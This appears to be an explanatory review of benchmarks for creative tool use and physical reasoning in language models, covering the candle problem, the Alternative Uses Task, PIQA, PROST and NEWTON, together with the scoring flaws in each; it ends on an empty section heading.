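# Benchmarks of creative problem solving and physical tool use in language models: what they measure and what they miss

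## What it means to test creative tool use

Creative tool use means solving a problem by using an object for something other than its intended purpose, in a way that would physically work. Examples include sawing through parcel tape with a key when there are no scissors and wedging a door with a folded newspaper when there is no doorstop. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1930s. More recently, AI researchers have built benchmarks for it, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. These benchmarks test language models, which produce text, and multimodal models, which also take images as input. Much of their vocabulary comes from the psychological research, particularly one experiment with a candle.

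### The candle problem

The German psychologist Karl Duncker published the candle problem in 1935. A person receives a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn without dripping wax on the table below. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this and try to tack the candle to the wall or glue it there with melted wax, neither of which works.

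Duncker then varied whether the tacks came inside the box or beside it. When they came inside, fewer people used the box as a platform, and those who did took longer, as German and Defeyter recount in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000). Duncker reasoned that people saw a box full of tacks only as a container. Psychologists use the term functional fixedness for this tendency to see an object only in its usual role, which blocks solutions that need another use.

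German and Defeyter ran their own version with 60 children aged five to seven. Each child had to help a toy bear get his lion down from a high shelf, using four building blocks, a small wooden box and distractors (objects that tempt the test-taker away from the right answer) such as a pencil, a ball and a coin. The blocks alone made too low a tower, but they reached the shelf when stacked on the upturned box. Half the children first saw the box with the other things inside it, and half saw it empty. Among the seven-year-olds, 89% of those who first saw the box empty used it, taking 29 seconds on average, compared with 40% and 115 seconds for those who first saw it full. The five-year-olds were about equally quick in both conditions. Each group had only ten children, but German and Defeyter report larger replications, with 100 children in all. In these, the older children's success rate fell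 from 89% to 18% when the box had started out full, while the younger children's stayed at about 65%. German and Defeyter favor the explanation that young children have a looser idea of what an object is for.

Both groups of seven-year-olds had the same objects and the same goal. Nearly all the children with the empty box worked out that it could be turned over to make a step, so children of that age can evidently do this. The other group had the same knowledge but did not think to use it.

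It is less clear that language models show anything that should be called fixedness. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that models overproduce conventional ideas, and more so as tasks become more complex. If this is fixedness, it probably comes from the models' training text, where the ordinary uses of boxes dominate, rather than from being shown a full box.

The candle problem itself is a poor test for a model because its solution appears in many textbooks and web pages, but it converts easily to a written format. In *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?*, participants saw a drawing of the objects on a screen and had eight minutes to type their solution, which is close to what a multimodal model gets.

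### Attributes, affordances and parts

One account that German and Defeyter discuss is that a container is hard to see as a platform because the two uses depend on different properties. A good container opens and shuts, while a good support is flat and sturdy. A person looking for a platform may overlook the box because thinking of a box brings to mind the properties of a container instead.

Benchmark builders call the properties of an object or its parts attributes. These can be physical (stiffness, sharpness, shape) or describe the object's current state (wet, open, empty). An affordance is an action that an object, or a part of it, makes possible for someone, such as cutting, propping or containing. The word comes from the American psychologist James J. Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal. By definition, an affordance depends on who is acting, so a box 12 centimetres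 high is a useful step for a toy bear but not for an adult who wants to reach a shelf.

It usually takes several attributes together to explain an affordance. The tack box can hold up a candle because its floor is flat and stiff enough to carry the weight, its wall is thin enough for a tack to go through, and it is empty or can be emptied. The floor carries the candle and the back wall takes the tacks. The point of each tack pierces the cardboard, and the head keeps the box from sliding off. Part-level reasoning means identifying which part of an object does the job, as well as which object. When the key is used to cut the parcel tape, the serrated edge does the cutting, not the rounded end that people hold. The answer "the key" doesn't show whether someone understood this or guessed.

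### New and useful

Psychology's standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, requires an idea to be both new and useful. Research on language models has adopted it. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) uses the same words, and *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) refers to ideas that are novel and appropriate. Usefulness is a matter of taste for a poem or a slogan, but mostly a matter of physics for tool use. Gluing a candle to the wall with its own wax, for example, is unusual but not useful, because the candle falls down.

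The two halves of the definition roughly match divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, and convergent thinking, which narrows them down to the one that works best. In the candle problem, a solver uses divergent thinking to come up with the box, the wax and the tacks as possible ways to hold the candle, and convergent thinking to reject the two that fail. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) designed the unconventional everyday problems in their *MacGyver* dataset so that solving one requires both kinds of thinking.

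### Three abilities in one score

The benchmarks in this field measure at least three abilities, often without separating them:

- knowing what objects are like, for example that a ceramic mug is stiff and a sock stretches;
- choosing an object for a job from those available;
- finding a use that is not the object's usual one.

A person or model can have one of these without the others. The seven-year-olds with the full box knew what boxes were like but failed to find the unusual use. A model can correctly pick a knife for cutting without any inventiveness. When a model fails to suggest a plastic ruler for prying open a lid, we can't tell from the score alone whether it misjudged the ruler's stiffness, preferred another object, or never considered using a ruler as a lever. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because the internet is full of household tips, and a use that is unusual for the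 object may be common in a model's training text.

*Functional fixedness in tool use* (Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people use with tools: functional knowledge (hammers go with nails), mechanical knowledge (a hammer is heavy, so it will also hold down papers in the wind) and manipulation knowledge (how to grip and swing it). In the paper's example, a layperson who learns what each tool in a watchmaker's kit is for will still handle most of them badly, and one who only handles them will guess few of their functions. People have to rely mostly on mechanical knowledge when they use an unfamiliar object, and they also draw on it when they improvise, because functional knowledge points them to a tool's usual use. Text-only tests can probe a model's functional and mechanical knowledge but barely test its manipulation knowledge.

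### Physical tools and software tools

In most writing about language models, "tool use" means calling other software, not handling physical objects such as boxes or hammers. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query, a few lines of code or a call to an API (an interface through which one program can use another). A separate program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it continues.

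Using physical objects creatively is a different skill from calling software tools, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. A software tool normally comes with a description of what it does and what input it accepts, and a model that uses it wrongly often gets an error message and can try again. A tack box has no complete list of its possible uses. And in a static test, which gives all the information at once and takes one answer, a model that proposes sticking the candle to the wall with melted wax gets no feedback that the candle would fall.

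### The Alternative Uses Task

The best-known creativity test with everyday objects is the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), which dates from around 1960. The test-taker is given the name of an object, traditionally a brick, and lists as many unusual uses for it as possible. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues, for example, gave students one minute for each of six objects and added up four scores: the number of answers, their rarity among all participants, the number of different categories, and the amount of detail. "A doorstop" earned no points for detail, while a doorstop that keeps a door from slamming in a strong wind earned two.

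None of those points depended on whether the idea would work, and some instructions explicitly allow ideas that wouldn't. Haase and colleagues gave 14 language models two versions of the task, one requiring practical and feasible uses and the other allowing "silly or strange" ones. An automatic scorer rated originality, and the researchers ranked the results against those of 151 people. The models landed on average at the 71st percentile when they could be silly and at the 63rd when they had to be practical. Answers that do well can be fanciful. In a comparison of people and models by Beaty and colleagues, the top-ranked model, Kimi K2, suggested using a brick as a "dumb-phone" that people could talk to on holidays away from screens and feel better.

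The AUT can show how widely ideas range. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared brick uses from 240 people with those from 66 language models, each of which supplied one list of ten. They converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and measured how far each list strayed from the common clusters of ideas, such as building things or weighing things down. The people's lists strayed much farther than the models'. People whose answers lay farther from anything the models had produced also received somewhat higher originality ratings from human judges, so the difference was not just human nonsense. The study did not measure whether any of the proposed uses would work.

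Some versions of the test do rate usefulness. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), human reviewers scored each use for originality, surprise and utility. But the listed uses aren't tied to a specific problem, so reviewers can only judge whether they sound useful in general. Carichon and colleagues object to all such tests because producing many distant ideas under minimal constraints reveals little about whether an idea is useful in its context.

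Some direct evidence from people also suggests that those who score well on the AUT are not necessarily better at practical improvising. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues gave 153 students six mechanical puzzles, each with three tools to choose from. Some students had first learned an ordinary function for the tools that was no help with the puzzles. This training made the simple puzzles harder, as functional fixedness predicts, but made no difference to the difficult ones. It hindered students less if they had a better intuitive grasp of physics or better fine motor skills, but their AUT scores were unrelated to how much it hindered them. This is one experiment with undergraduates and a very short AUT, and it may not apply to language models, but it is a good reason not to treat a high AUT score as evidence of skill with tools.

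### Four ways of scoring

Unlike the AUT, benchmarks of creative tool use set a goal and count an answer as right only if it meets that goal. There are four common ways to decide whether it does. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from listed options and a program checks the choice; for the candle, the options might be the box, the wax and the matchbook. This is cheap and exact, but the model only has to recognise the box, not think of it. With human rating, the model writes out a solution and people judge it, as in MacGyver, where they decided whether each solution was feasible and efficient. This allows for answers nobody foresaw, but each one is expensive to grade. An LLM judge is a language model that grades solutions in the same way, usually with written criteria. It is much cheaper than human rating, but it may make the same mistakes as the models it grades. Judges also differ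 in strictness, so Beaty and colleagues used three from different companies and corrected for how lenient each one was. The last method is to match the answer against a gold answer, the one that the benchmark's makers count as correct. The model has to name the intended object, and sometimes also the part of it to use. For the candle that would be the box, and perhaps its floor. A model that proposed folding the matchbook cover into a shelf and pinning it up would get no credit, even if the shelf would hold the candle.

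## PIQA and PROST: multiple-choice questions about everyday physics

PIQA (2019) and PROST (2021) test whether a language model knows how everyday objects behave by having it choose from a list of answers. PIQA offers two ways of doing a household job, one of which wouldn't work. PROST usually offers four objects or surfaces and asks, for example, which would be the easiest to stack or the hardest to slide a brick across. Both test knowledge of objects far more than improvisation, since the right answer is always among the options. PIQA and PROST also use their results to argue that a model can't learn how the physical world works from text alone.

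### Writing the PIQA questions

Each question in PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) gives a goal and two solutions, exactly one of which is right. In *PIQA* (2019), Bisk, Zellers and colleagues report that they first asked the annotators they paid to write questions for household tasks and tools to do them with. The annotators mostly came up with forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely considered the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. This looks a lot like functional fixedness in the annotators.

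To get around this, the team gave each annotator a link to a project on instructables.com, a website where hobbyists post instructions for making things. One project was called "1 Sock, 3 Products". The annotator skimmed the project for inspiration, then wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", meaning a wrong solution that sounds reasonable. Other annotators checked the results, and the team dropped questions on which people disagreed. This also removed questions that only a specialist could answer, such as those with obscure woodworking terms. About 16,000 questions remained for training, 2,000 for development and 3,000 for testing.

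In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. In a question about removing the stem of a strawberry, both solutions involve pushing a straw through the fruit, one from the top and the other from the bottom. Only pushing from the bottom pops the stem off. This overlap makes it hard to find the answer by matching topics.

Annotators still have writing habits, and a model can learn to spot a trick answer by its style. Bisk and colleagues therefore ran a filter called AFLite. They set aside 5,000 questions, trained the language model BERT on them, and used it to convert every remaining question into a list of numbers. Then they trained many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists and removed the questions that the classifiers could easily answer. Nobody has to identify the giveaways in advance, but the filter makes the benchmark especially hard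 for BERT because BERT produced the numbers.

### Judging an unusual use

One PIQA question asks how to add feet to a coaster. The correct solution is to cut four slices from a glue stick and glue them on. The wrong one is to put a board under the coaster and fasten it with zip ties and a glue gun. Although a glue stick is made for gluing, slices of it are small, solid and easy to cut to the same height, so they work as feet. RoBERTa, the best model in the original paper, chose the board. Another question asks how to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into either a trash bag or a tin can and then close it with a rubber band.

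These are good examples of creative tool use, but someone else has already come up with the ideas. A model only has to judge whether sliced glue stick would make better feet than a board, and it may not even need to do that if the original project from the website was in its training data.

### PIQA scores, then and now

People scored 94.9% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. The human figure is a majority vote among annotators who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test, so a typical person answering alone would probably do somewhat worse. RoBERTa scored 77.1% on the final test after training on PIQA's own training questions. An early GPT model scored 69.2%, and BERT scored 66.8%.

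Bisk and colleagues looked at questions where the two solutions differed by a single word, and found that RoBERTa's accuracy varied with the word. The model was right 90% of the time when the word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". With "before", "after", "top" and "bottom" it did little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that spoons are easy because they have few uses. Water has many more properties and uses, and swapping it for milk or alcohol can ruin a recipe or start a fire.

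Later evaluations usually skip the training step. For a base model, which continues text but hasn't learned to follow instructions, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each solution as a continuation of the goal. It adjusts for length and counts the more probable solution as the answer. This approach is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no practice questions or worked examples. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports zero-shot scores of 79.1% for the largest version of GPT-3 and 77.9% for the open model the paper is named after. Those scores are about the same as RoBERTa's, which required training on 16,000 practice questions.

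PIQA is now a routine check for small models. *HobbyLM* (2026), which presents a family of models trained on a hobbyist's budget, includes it in a standard set of older tests. In that comparison, average scores were more closely related to the amount of training text than to model size. A multilingual successor to PIQA gives the best indication of how well stronger models can answer this type of question.

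### Global PIQA

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA* (2025). Its main part contains 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. Nearly all were written in that language rather than translated, and about 60% involve local foods, customs or other cultural knowledge. The organisers widened the scope beyond physics because many contributors submitted questions about other kinds of common sense. A second part contains 103 four-option questions with little cultural content, translated from English into 131 varieties.

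The updated version of the paper tests models from 2026. Some of the closed models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90% on both the locally written questions and the translated ones. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% and 82.4% respectively. So models answer most PIQA-style questions correctly in the languages that dominate their training text, but they do much worse in other languages. On the translated questions, Gemma averaged 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of Sub-Saharan Africa. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, even the best model got only 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

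The translated questions are about the same objects in every language, so a model that answers correctly in English but fails in Ekpeye probably doesn't understand the question, rather than lacking the knowledge of physics. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on translated questions but 72% on those written by Lingala speakers, which suggests gaps in local knowledge. But with only 100 questions per language, a score of 72% could easily be off by eight or nine points, and the locally written sets also differ in difficulty.

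Translation caused further problems, because a physical question that seems free of culture in English may not be. The organisers had to drop a question about sugar melting or dissolving because at least 25 of the language varieties use one verb for both. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so two more questions had to be removed from the Ekpeye set.

### Building PROST from templates

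Compass directions also appear in PROST (Physical Reasoning about Objects through Space and Time), one of the English benchmarks that inspired Global PIQA's translated questions. Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) took nearly the opposite approach to PIQA. They felt that a model would need thousands of human experiences to reason through PIQA's questions about egg yolks and garbage-bag pillows, so they chose ten simple concepts and a small vocabulary. They wrote 14 templates by hand and had a program fill in the blanks. They provided no training questions, so that models couldn't learn the test's quirks from them.

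In one of the templates for mass, four objects moving at the same speed each hit a stationary hockey puck, and the question is which object's puck slides the longest distance. The objects come from a list of six, ordered by weight: leaf, coin, egg, apple, brick, microwave. With a coin, an apple, a leaf and a brick, the answer is the brick, or the leaf if "longest" is changed to "shortest". A model has to know which object is heaviest and that a heavier one knocks the puck farther. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways to pick four of the six objects in order, and each has two versions of the question, for a total of 720 questions.

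The stacking template works differently because it divides objects into five that stack well (books, blocks, boxes, coins, plates) and five that don't (balls, bottles, eggs, flowers, lamps). In one version, a person might be trying to stack books, eggs, lamps and flowers, and the model has to choose the easiest to stack. There are five choices for the stackable object, 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ordered choices for the other three, and four positions for the stackable one, which makes 1,200 questions. The reversed version puts one object that doesn't stack well among three that do, and the model has to choose the hardest to stack. That adds another 1,200 questions.

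| Concepts | Templates | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 2 | 12 + 4 | 16 |
| Mass, height, circumference | 6 | 3 × 2 × 720 | 4,320 |
| Stacking, rolling, grasping, breaking, sliding, bouncing | 6 | 6 × 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Total | 14 | | 18,736 |

PROST covers less than its total number of questions suggests. All 2,400 stacking questions use the same ten objects, so a model that is wrong about lamps will make the same mistake hundreds of times. The headline scores average over concepts rather than questions, so the 16 questions on direction count as much as the 2,400 on stacking.

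Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call PROST trivially solvable for humans. Their evidence is that nine people checked the object lists and agreed completely on the orderings by weight and size, and 94.6% of the time on which objects belong in which group. This suggests the answer key is reliable, but it doesn't measure how well people answer the questions.

### How the models of 2021 did

The models did poorly. Of those that had only general training on text and could be scored on all ten concepts, a version of ALBERT did best, with 31.8%, against 25% for guessing. UnifiedQA-3B, which was further trained on eight question-answering datasets, got 46.7%, but the researchers left sliding out of its evaluation for technical reasons. Its scores varied widely by concept, with 81.4% on breaking but 24.8% on both grasping and bouncing.

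Even some of the better results may not reflect knowledge of physics. The models averaged 36.5% on mass, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But the second mass template puts only two objects on a seesaw while still listing four as options. A model that picked at random between those two would be right half the time. If it also guessed at random among all four options in the other template, which is about hockey pucks, it would average 37.5% on mass without knowing which objects are heavier.

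Because PROST contains every ordering of the objects, the researchers could check whether the order affected the models' answers, and it did, though it shouldn't have. T5, a family of models from Google, scored 52.4% when the right object was mentioned first and 1.9% when it was mentioned third. Across all the models, the averages for the four positions were 35.7%, 25.0%, 9.0% and 40.0%, so the models strongly favoured the first and last objects. The overall score doesn't reveal this bias, because a model would score near 25% whether it picked at random or always picked the last object.

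The other check compared scores on the two versions of each question, such as "most likely to break" and "least likely to break". The scores differed by about 18 points on average, and by 30.6 points for the largest GPT-2 model. The gap was largest, at 89.6 points, for the smaller RoBERTa model on questions about breaking. Its average score on those questions was 45.0%, so it was right about 90% of the time with one wording and almost never with the other.

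A model that knew nothing about breaking would still get 25% by luck. To score near zero, RoBERTa had to separate the fragile objects from the sturdy ones almost perfectly and then choose from the same group whatever the question asked. It had evidently learned to associate glasses and eggs with breaking but didn't use the difference between "most" and "least", neither of which is clear from its average of 45%.

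Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also trained UnifiedQA-3B on PIQA to see whether this would improve its PROST scores, but the scores fell. They suspect that the model learned PIQA's style and format rather than the physics the two benchmarks share. The drop may be specific to this pair of tests. In *TEXT2AFFORD* (2024), Adak, Agrawal and colleagues asked models which of 15 actions, such as grasping, throwing or sitting on, a person could perform with an object mentioned in a sentence. Training on PIQA raised the larger RoBERTa model's accuracy on this task from 55% to 64%.

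### Does physical understanding need physical experience?

Both teams took the poor results as a sign that models lacked experience of the world. Bisk and colleagues point to reporting bias, which means that people tend not to write down what everyone knows. Few texts warn against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick, so a model that learns from text has little chance to learn that it's a bad idea. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add that children grab, push and play with things before they can talk, and attach words to those experiences later. Adak and colleagues connect the idea to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that models exposed only to text may never learn what the text means.

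The claim that language models need physical experience can be about test scores or about understanding, and only the claim about scores is easy to check. Bisk and colleagues expected that models trained on large amounts of web text might eventually beat people on PIQA, and wrote that matching human scores through heavy training on similar questions was "not the point". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also warn that a high score on PROST wouldn't guarantee physical reasoning. Any score is therefore compatible with the view that understanding requires experience.

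The largest T5 model that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested had 48 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the smallest, but scored only about six points higher. They concluded that even much larger amounts of general text were unlikely to bring "more than marginal improvements", and this prediction held up well for a few years. The first two rows below come from *GPT-NeoX-20B* and the last two from Adak and colleagues. All the scores are zero-shot.

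| Model | PIQA (guessing: 50%) | PROST (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 79.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 77.9% | 29.6% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 72% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 36% |

GPT-3 had the best PIQA score of the four and the worst PROST score, barely above guessing. GPT-NeoX-20B has about 13 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, but it did no better on PROST than GPT-2. Llama-3-8B scored higher, but 36% is still poor. The question format may explain some of the low scores. Adak and colleagues measured 13% for FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller relative of the model in the table, and ignorance of physics alone can't explain a score that far below the 25% expected from guessing.

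No leading model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on the full PROST. The closest thing is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which turns PROST into 1,200 pairs of simpler questions. Each pair compares two objects. For example, one question asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the other asks which is harder to stack. A model gets credit only if both answers are right. Guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs, and a model that gave the same answer for "easier" and "harder", as RoBERTa apparently did for "most" and "least", would get none.

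Han and colleagues tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They kept a task only if a model got both answers right on at least 60% of pairs. PROST was kept, so at least one of the six must have reached that threshold. Average performance across PROST and eight other physical tasks was 81%. GPT-2, which they ran for comparison, did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks.

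Choosing between two objects is easier than choosing among four, but if that explained the whole improvement, GPT-2 should have improved too. The newer models are larger and were trained on far more text and to follow instructions, but we can't tell how much each difference contributed. PROST has also been public since 2021, so its questions may have been in some models' training data. Still, going from chance to at least 60% on such pairs is more than a marginal gain, and these models achieved it by learning from text. The prediction looks wrong for the two-object version, but it hasn't been tested on the original with current models. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy on seven of the other physical tasks was too low until they put two worked examples in the prompt, so the newer models are still sensitive to how a question is presented.

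In their main experiment, they identified the 0.1% of neurons (a network's internal units) that mattered most for the answer to each task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been for the opposite question. Doing this with the neurons for one physical task lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points on other physical tasks, but only 4 on non-physical tasks. The models thus seem to use some of the same neurons for different physical questions, which would be odd if they were just recalling a separate set of phrases for each. The experiment doesn't show whether this amounts to an understanding of physics.

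If models lack experience, training on pictures might help, but the evidence is mixed. When Adak and colleagues combined RoBERTa's predictions with those of CLIP, a model that links images and text, accuracy rose from 55% to 61%. Training RoBERTa on just 124 written examples raised it to 77%. Another version of RoBERTa, which had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did better with pictures (79%) than with written examples (72%).

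*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 multimodal models on conservation, the principle that some quantities stay the same when things change shape or position, as when someone pours water into a taller glass. The models ranged from 1 to 76 billion parameters, but size explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores. Larger models did somewhat better on control questions where the quantity really changed, which the paper attributes to a growing bias towards answering that something has changed. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had recommended training on several kinds of input that mirror human experience. Images are only a small part of that experience, since children who learn about conservation have usually poured water themselves.

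## NEWTON: rating the physical properties of objects

NEWTON, a benchmark from 2023, covers far more objects than PROST. People rated about 700 kinds of household object for properties such as stiffness and sharpness. The ratings let researchers test separately whether a model knows an object's properties and whether it can pick a suitable object for a job. GPT-4, the strongest model in the original tests, scored much better at picking objects than at describing them, although the designers had expected describing to be easier.

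### Collecting the ratings

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) took their objects from four collections of 3D models. They matched each 3D model's title to the nearest entry in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, then removed duplicates, vague categories and things people can't handle. After pilot studies, they settled on eight attributes: malleability, elasticity, stiffness, softness, sharpness, surface smoothness, surface hardness and brittleness.

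Annotators saw the name of an object category, ten pictures of objects in it, and a question with three possible answers. For stiffness, the question was how much weight the object can bear before it deforms or cracks. "Low" meant very little, and "high" meant easily more than 10 kilograms. At least four people rated each pair of object and attribute. With 700 objects and 8 attributes, there are 5,600 possible pairs, and the team collected over 20,000 ratings.

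They then kept a pair only if at least 75% of its annotators (three out of four) agreed on an answer at one end of the scale. This left about 2,800 pairs, or half of them.

This filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes many of the objects that matter for improvising. The sharpness scale is based partly on intended use. "High" means designed to pierce, and "moderate" means an object may have sharp corners or edges but isn't designed to pierce. A house key that could saw through parcel tape would be moderate at best, so the filter would remove it.

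All eight attributes describe an object's material or surface, and none covers its weight, size or overall shape. The ratings apply to whole objects, so a knife gets one sharpness rating for its blade and handle together. *CreativityBench* (2026) has a larger database that also describes each object's parts.

### Rating, comparing and choosing

Wang and colleagues used these ratings to generate 160,000 questions in three tracks. They ordered the tracks based on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks comprehension below application and application below analysis.

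In the rating track, the model answers nearly the same questions as the annotators did. For example, it might have to rate how easily a sudden impact would shatter an object, choosing from low, moderate and high.

In the comparison track, the model compares objects on a named attribute. One question format is true-or-false statements, such as "Grater is more sharp than clothing." The other is multiple choice with four options, such as which is the sharpest of an antacid, a thumbtack, a dress suit and a baseball glove.

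The scenario track describes a situation without naming the attribute. In one of its nine templates, someone needs to hammer a nail into a solid wooden board and has four objects to choose from. The right one has a hard surface, is stiff and doesn't break easily. In another, someone wants to open plastic packaging and needs something sharp. The nail question comes closer to creative tool use because the right answer doesn't have to be a hammer, whereas the right answer to the packaging question is always something designed to pierce.

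| Track | Guessing | GPT-4 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | about 28% | 49.7% | 19.6% |
| Comparison | 50% (true or false), 25% (four options) | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Scenario | 25% | 87.7% | 44.5% |

These scores are from 2023, and some of the weaker models failed for reasons unrelated to physics. Dolly, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 3.0% on the true-or-false statements, where random guessing would score 50%. Asked whether ginger is less soft than a birthday cake, it wrote several paragraphs about what makes an adult human soft or hard.

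### The human score of 84%

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 scored 50% on the rating track and people scored 84%. The human figure, 84.4% before rounding, is how often the annotators agreed with the majority rating, which included their own ratings. No separate group of people took the test. If the same filter applied to these questions, the figure couldn't have been below 75%.

GPT-4's score comes from a different formula, given in the paper's appendix:

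agreement = (share of questions where the model matches the human majority) × (share of human answers that match the majority)

If a model matched the majority every time, the first factor would be 100% and its score would equal the second, the annotators' agreement. This human figure is therefore the highest score a model can get. For brittleness it was 82.6%, and whether the 50% is a poor result or a decent one depends on how far below that maximum one expects a good model to fall.

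One way to make the comparison fairer is to leave out the second factor for GPT-4, which matched the majority on 57.1% of questions, against the annotators' 84.4%. Another is to apply GPT-4's formula to the annotators, which would give them about 71% (roughly 84.4% × 84.4%), against GPT-4's 49.7%. Either way, GPT-4 is clearly behind, but by 21 to 27 points instead of 35. These gaps are approximate because the human figure is a plain average of the eight attributes, while the models' overall scores seem to give more weight to attributes with more questions. A plain average would lower GPT-4's 49.7% to 44.9%.

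### Giving the same answer every time

A larger problem with the rating track is that several models got the same score on some attributes. Three scored 61.9% on surface smoothness, and five scored 6.1% on brittleness. Models with different knowledge would rarely tie like this, but they could easily tie if each gave the same answer to every question about an attribute.

The numbers fit this explanation well. If the filter removed every pair that people rated as moderate, only the two ends of the scale can be right. A model that always picks one end gets some of the questions right, and a model that always picks the other end gets all the rest. Their two scores should then add up to the highest possible score, which is the human figure. For three attributes, they do:

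| Attribute | Lower score | Higher score | Sum | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 9.3% (three models) | 79.8% (Flan-T5-Base) | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Malleability | 9.8% (Flan-T5-Large) | 77.0% (Flan-T5-Base) | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Brittleness | 6.1% (five models) | 76.5% (GPT-4) | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Flan-T5-Base, a small model with 250 million parameters, came second overall on the rating track, ahead of a version 12 times its size. Wang and colleagues describe it as strong on elasticity, stiffness, smoothness and malleability, and suggest that the style of the questions suited some model sizes better than others. It seems more likely that the model kept repeating one answer, which happened to be a common correct answer.

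GPT-4's best result may have the same explanation. It scored 76.5% on brittleness, exactly what a model would score by always choosing the more common end of the scale. That could be a coincidence, since errors in both directions can add up to the same total. But brittleness was GPT-4's second-worst attribute in the comparison track, which would be strange if it could reliably identify objects that shatter. On elasticity, malleability and smoothness, GPT-4 scored much lower than a model could by repeating one well-chosen answer.

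GPT-4's worst results are also weak evidence about its knowledge. It matched the majority answer on only 10.3% of the stiffness questions, where random guessing among the three options would give 33%. Wang and colleagues list a tendency to choose the middle option among the models' common mistakes. If "moderate" is never the right answer, a model that hedges by choosing it gets the question wrong, even if it can correctly rank a brick as stiffer than a sponge. Flan-T5-Small scored 0.0% on all eight attributes, as a model would if it always chose the middle option.

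### Why the scenarios came out best

This explains much of the gap between the rating track and the other two. Picking the stiffest of four objects doesn't require deciding where "moderate" ends and "high" begins, and a model can't default to a middle rating. GPT-4 scored 73.8% on the four-option stiffness questions and 95.7% on a scenario about what to put at the bottom of a backpack, which depends on stiffness and brittleness. The rating track evidently failed to measure much of GPT-4's knowledge of stiffness.

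The gap between comparisons and scenarios is harder to explain. Some of it comes from the true-or-false statements, on which GPT-4 got 69.6%. Counting only four-option questions, its comparison score rises to 78.7%, against 87.7% for the scenarios. The mix of attributes also differs, but two of the nine scenarios depend on sharpness alone and can be compared more directly. GPT-4 got 98.5% when asked for the most or least sharp object, but 91.8% when it had to remove the dangerous object from a children's play table and 77.9% when it had to open the packaging. For sharpness, at least, leaving the attribute unnamed made the task harder, as the designers had expected.

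Many of the other scenarios combine attributes, which probably makes them easier. The correct object for driving a nail is hard, stiff and tough, while the other three options are meant to be the opposite, so a model that is wrong about one attribute can still find the answer from the other two. GPT-4 scored 96.8% on this template, but between 67.8% and 84.8% on four-option questions about the three attributes separately.

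A model may also be able to answer some scenarios without using information about the objects' attributes. Plenty of text mentions opening packages with scissors, so a model can choose scissors because people use them for this, which is functional knowledge in the sense of Munoz-Rubke and colleagues. The scenario track can't distinguish this from working out that the job needs something sharp and that scissors are sharp.

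Unlike GPT-4, most of the weaker models did worse on the scenarios than on the comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 60.9% on comparisons to 54.7% on scenarios, and Flan-T5-XL fell from 64.4% to 54.2%. On the play table, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 22.1%, slightly worse than guessing. So the scenarios seem to require something extra that GPT-4 could usually manage but the other models often couldn't.

GPT-4 did badly in only one scenario, in which a robot sorts objects by tossing them into bins and the model must say which object to remove. It scored 50.8%, but the question may be at fault, because the paper lists the relevant attributes as low brittleness and high elasticity. These describe an object that would survive the toss, not one that should be removed. If the gold answers follow this list, GPT-4 lost points for sensible choices. The paper also gives examples of further questions that people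 could generate from the ratings, and one of these has a doubtful answer too. The model must choose which of a cigarette, a nutcracker, a breechcloth and a bandanna should go at the bottom of a box, and the answer given is the breechcloth.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores about as much as the track did. Wang and colleagues tried three phrasings of the comparison questions on GPT-4, and its four-option scores were 79.2%, 66.4% and 71.0%. Adding instructions with eight worked examples to each prompt raised its true-or-false score to 80.8% but lowered its four-option score to 58.2%. Because changes to the prompt moved scores this much, a nine-point difference between comparisons and scenarios is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better at one than the other.

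### Training on NEWTON

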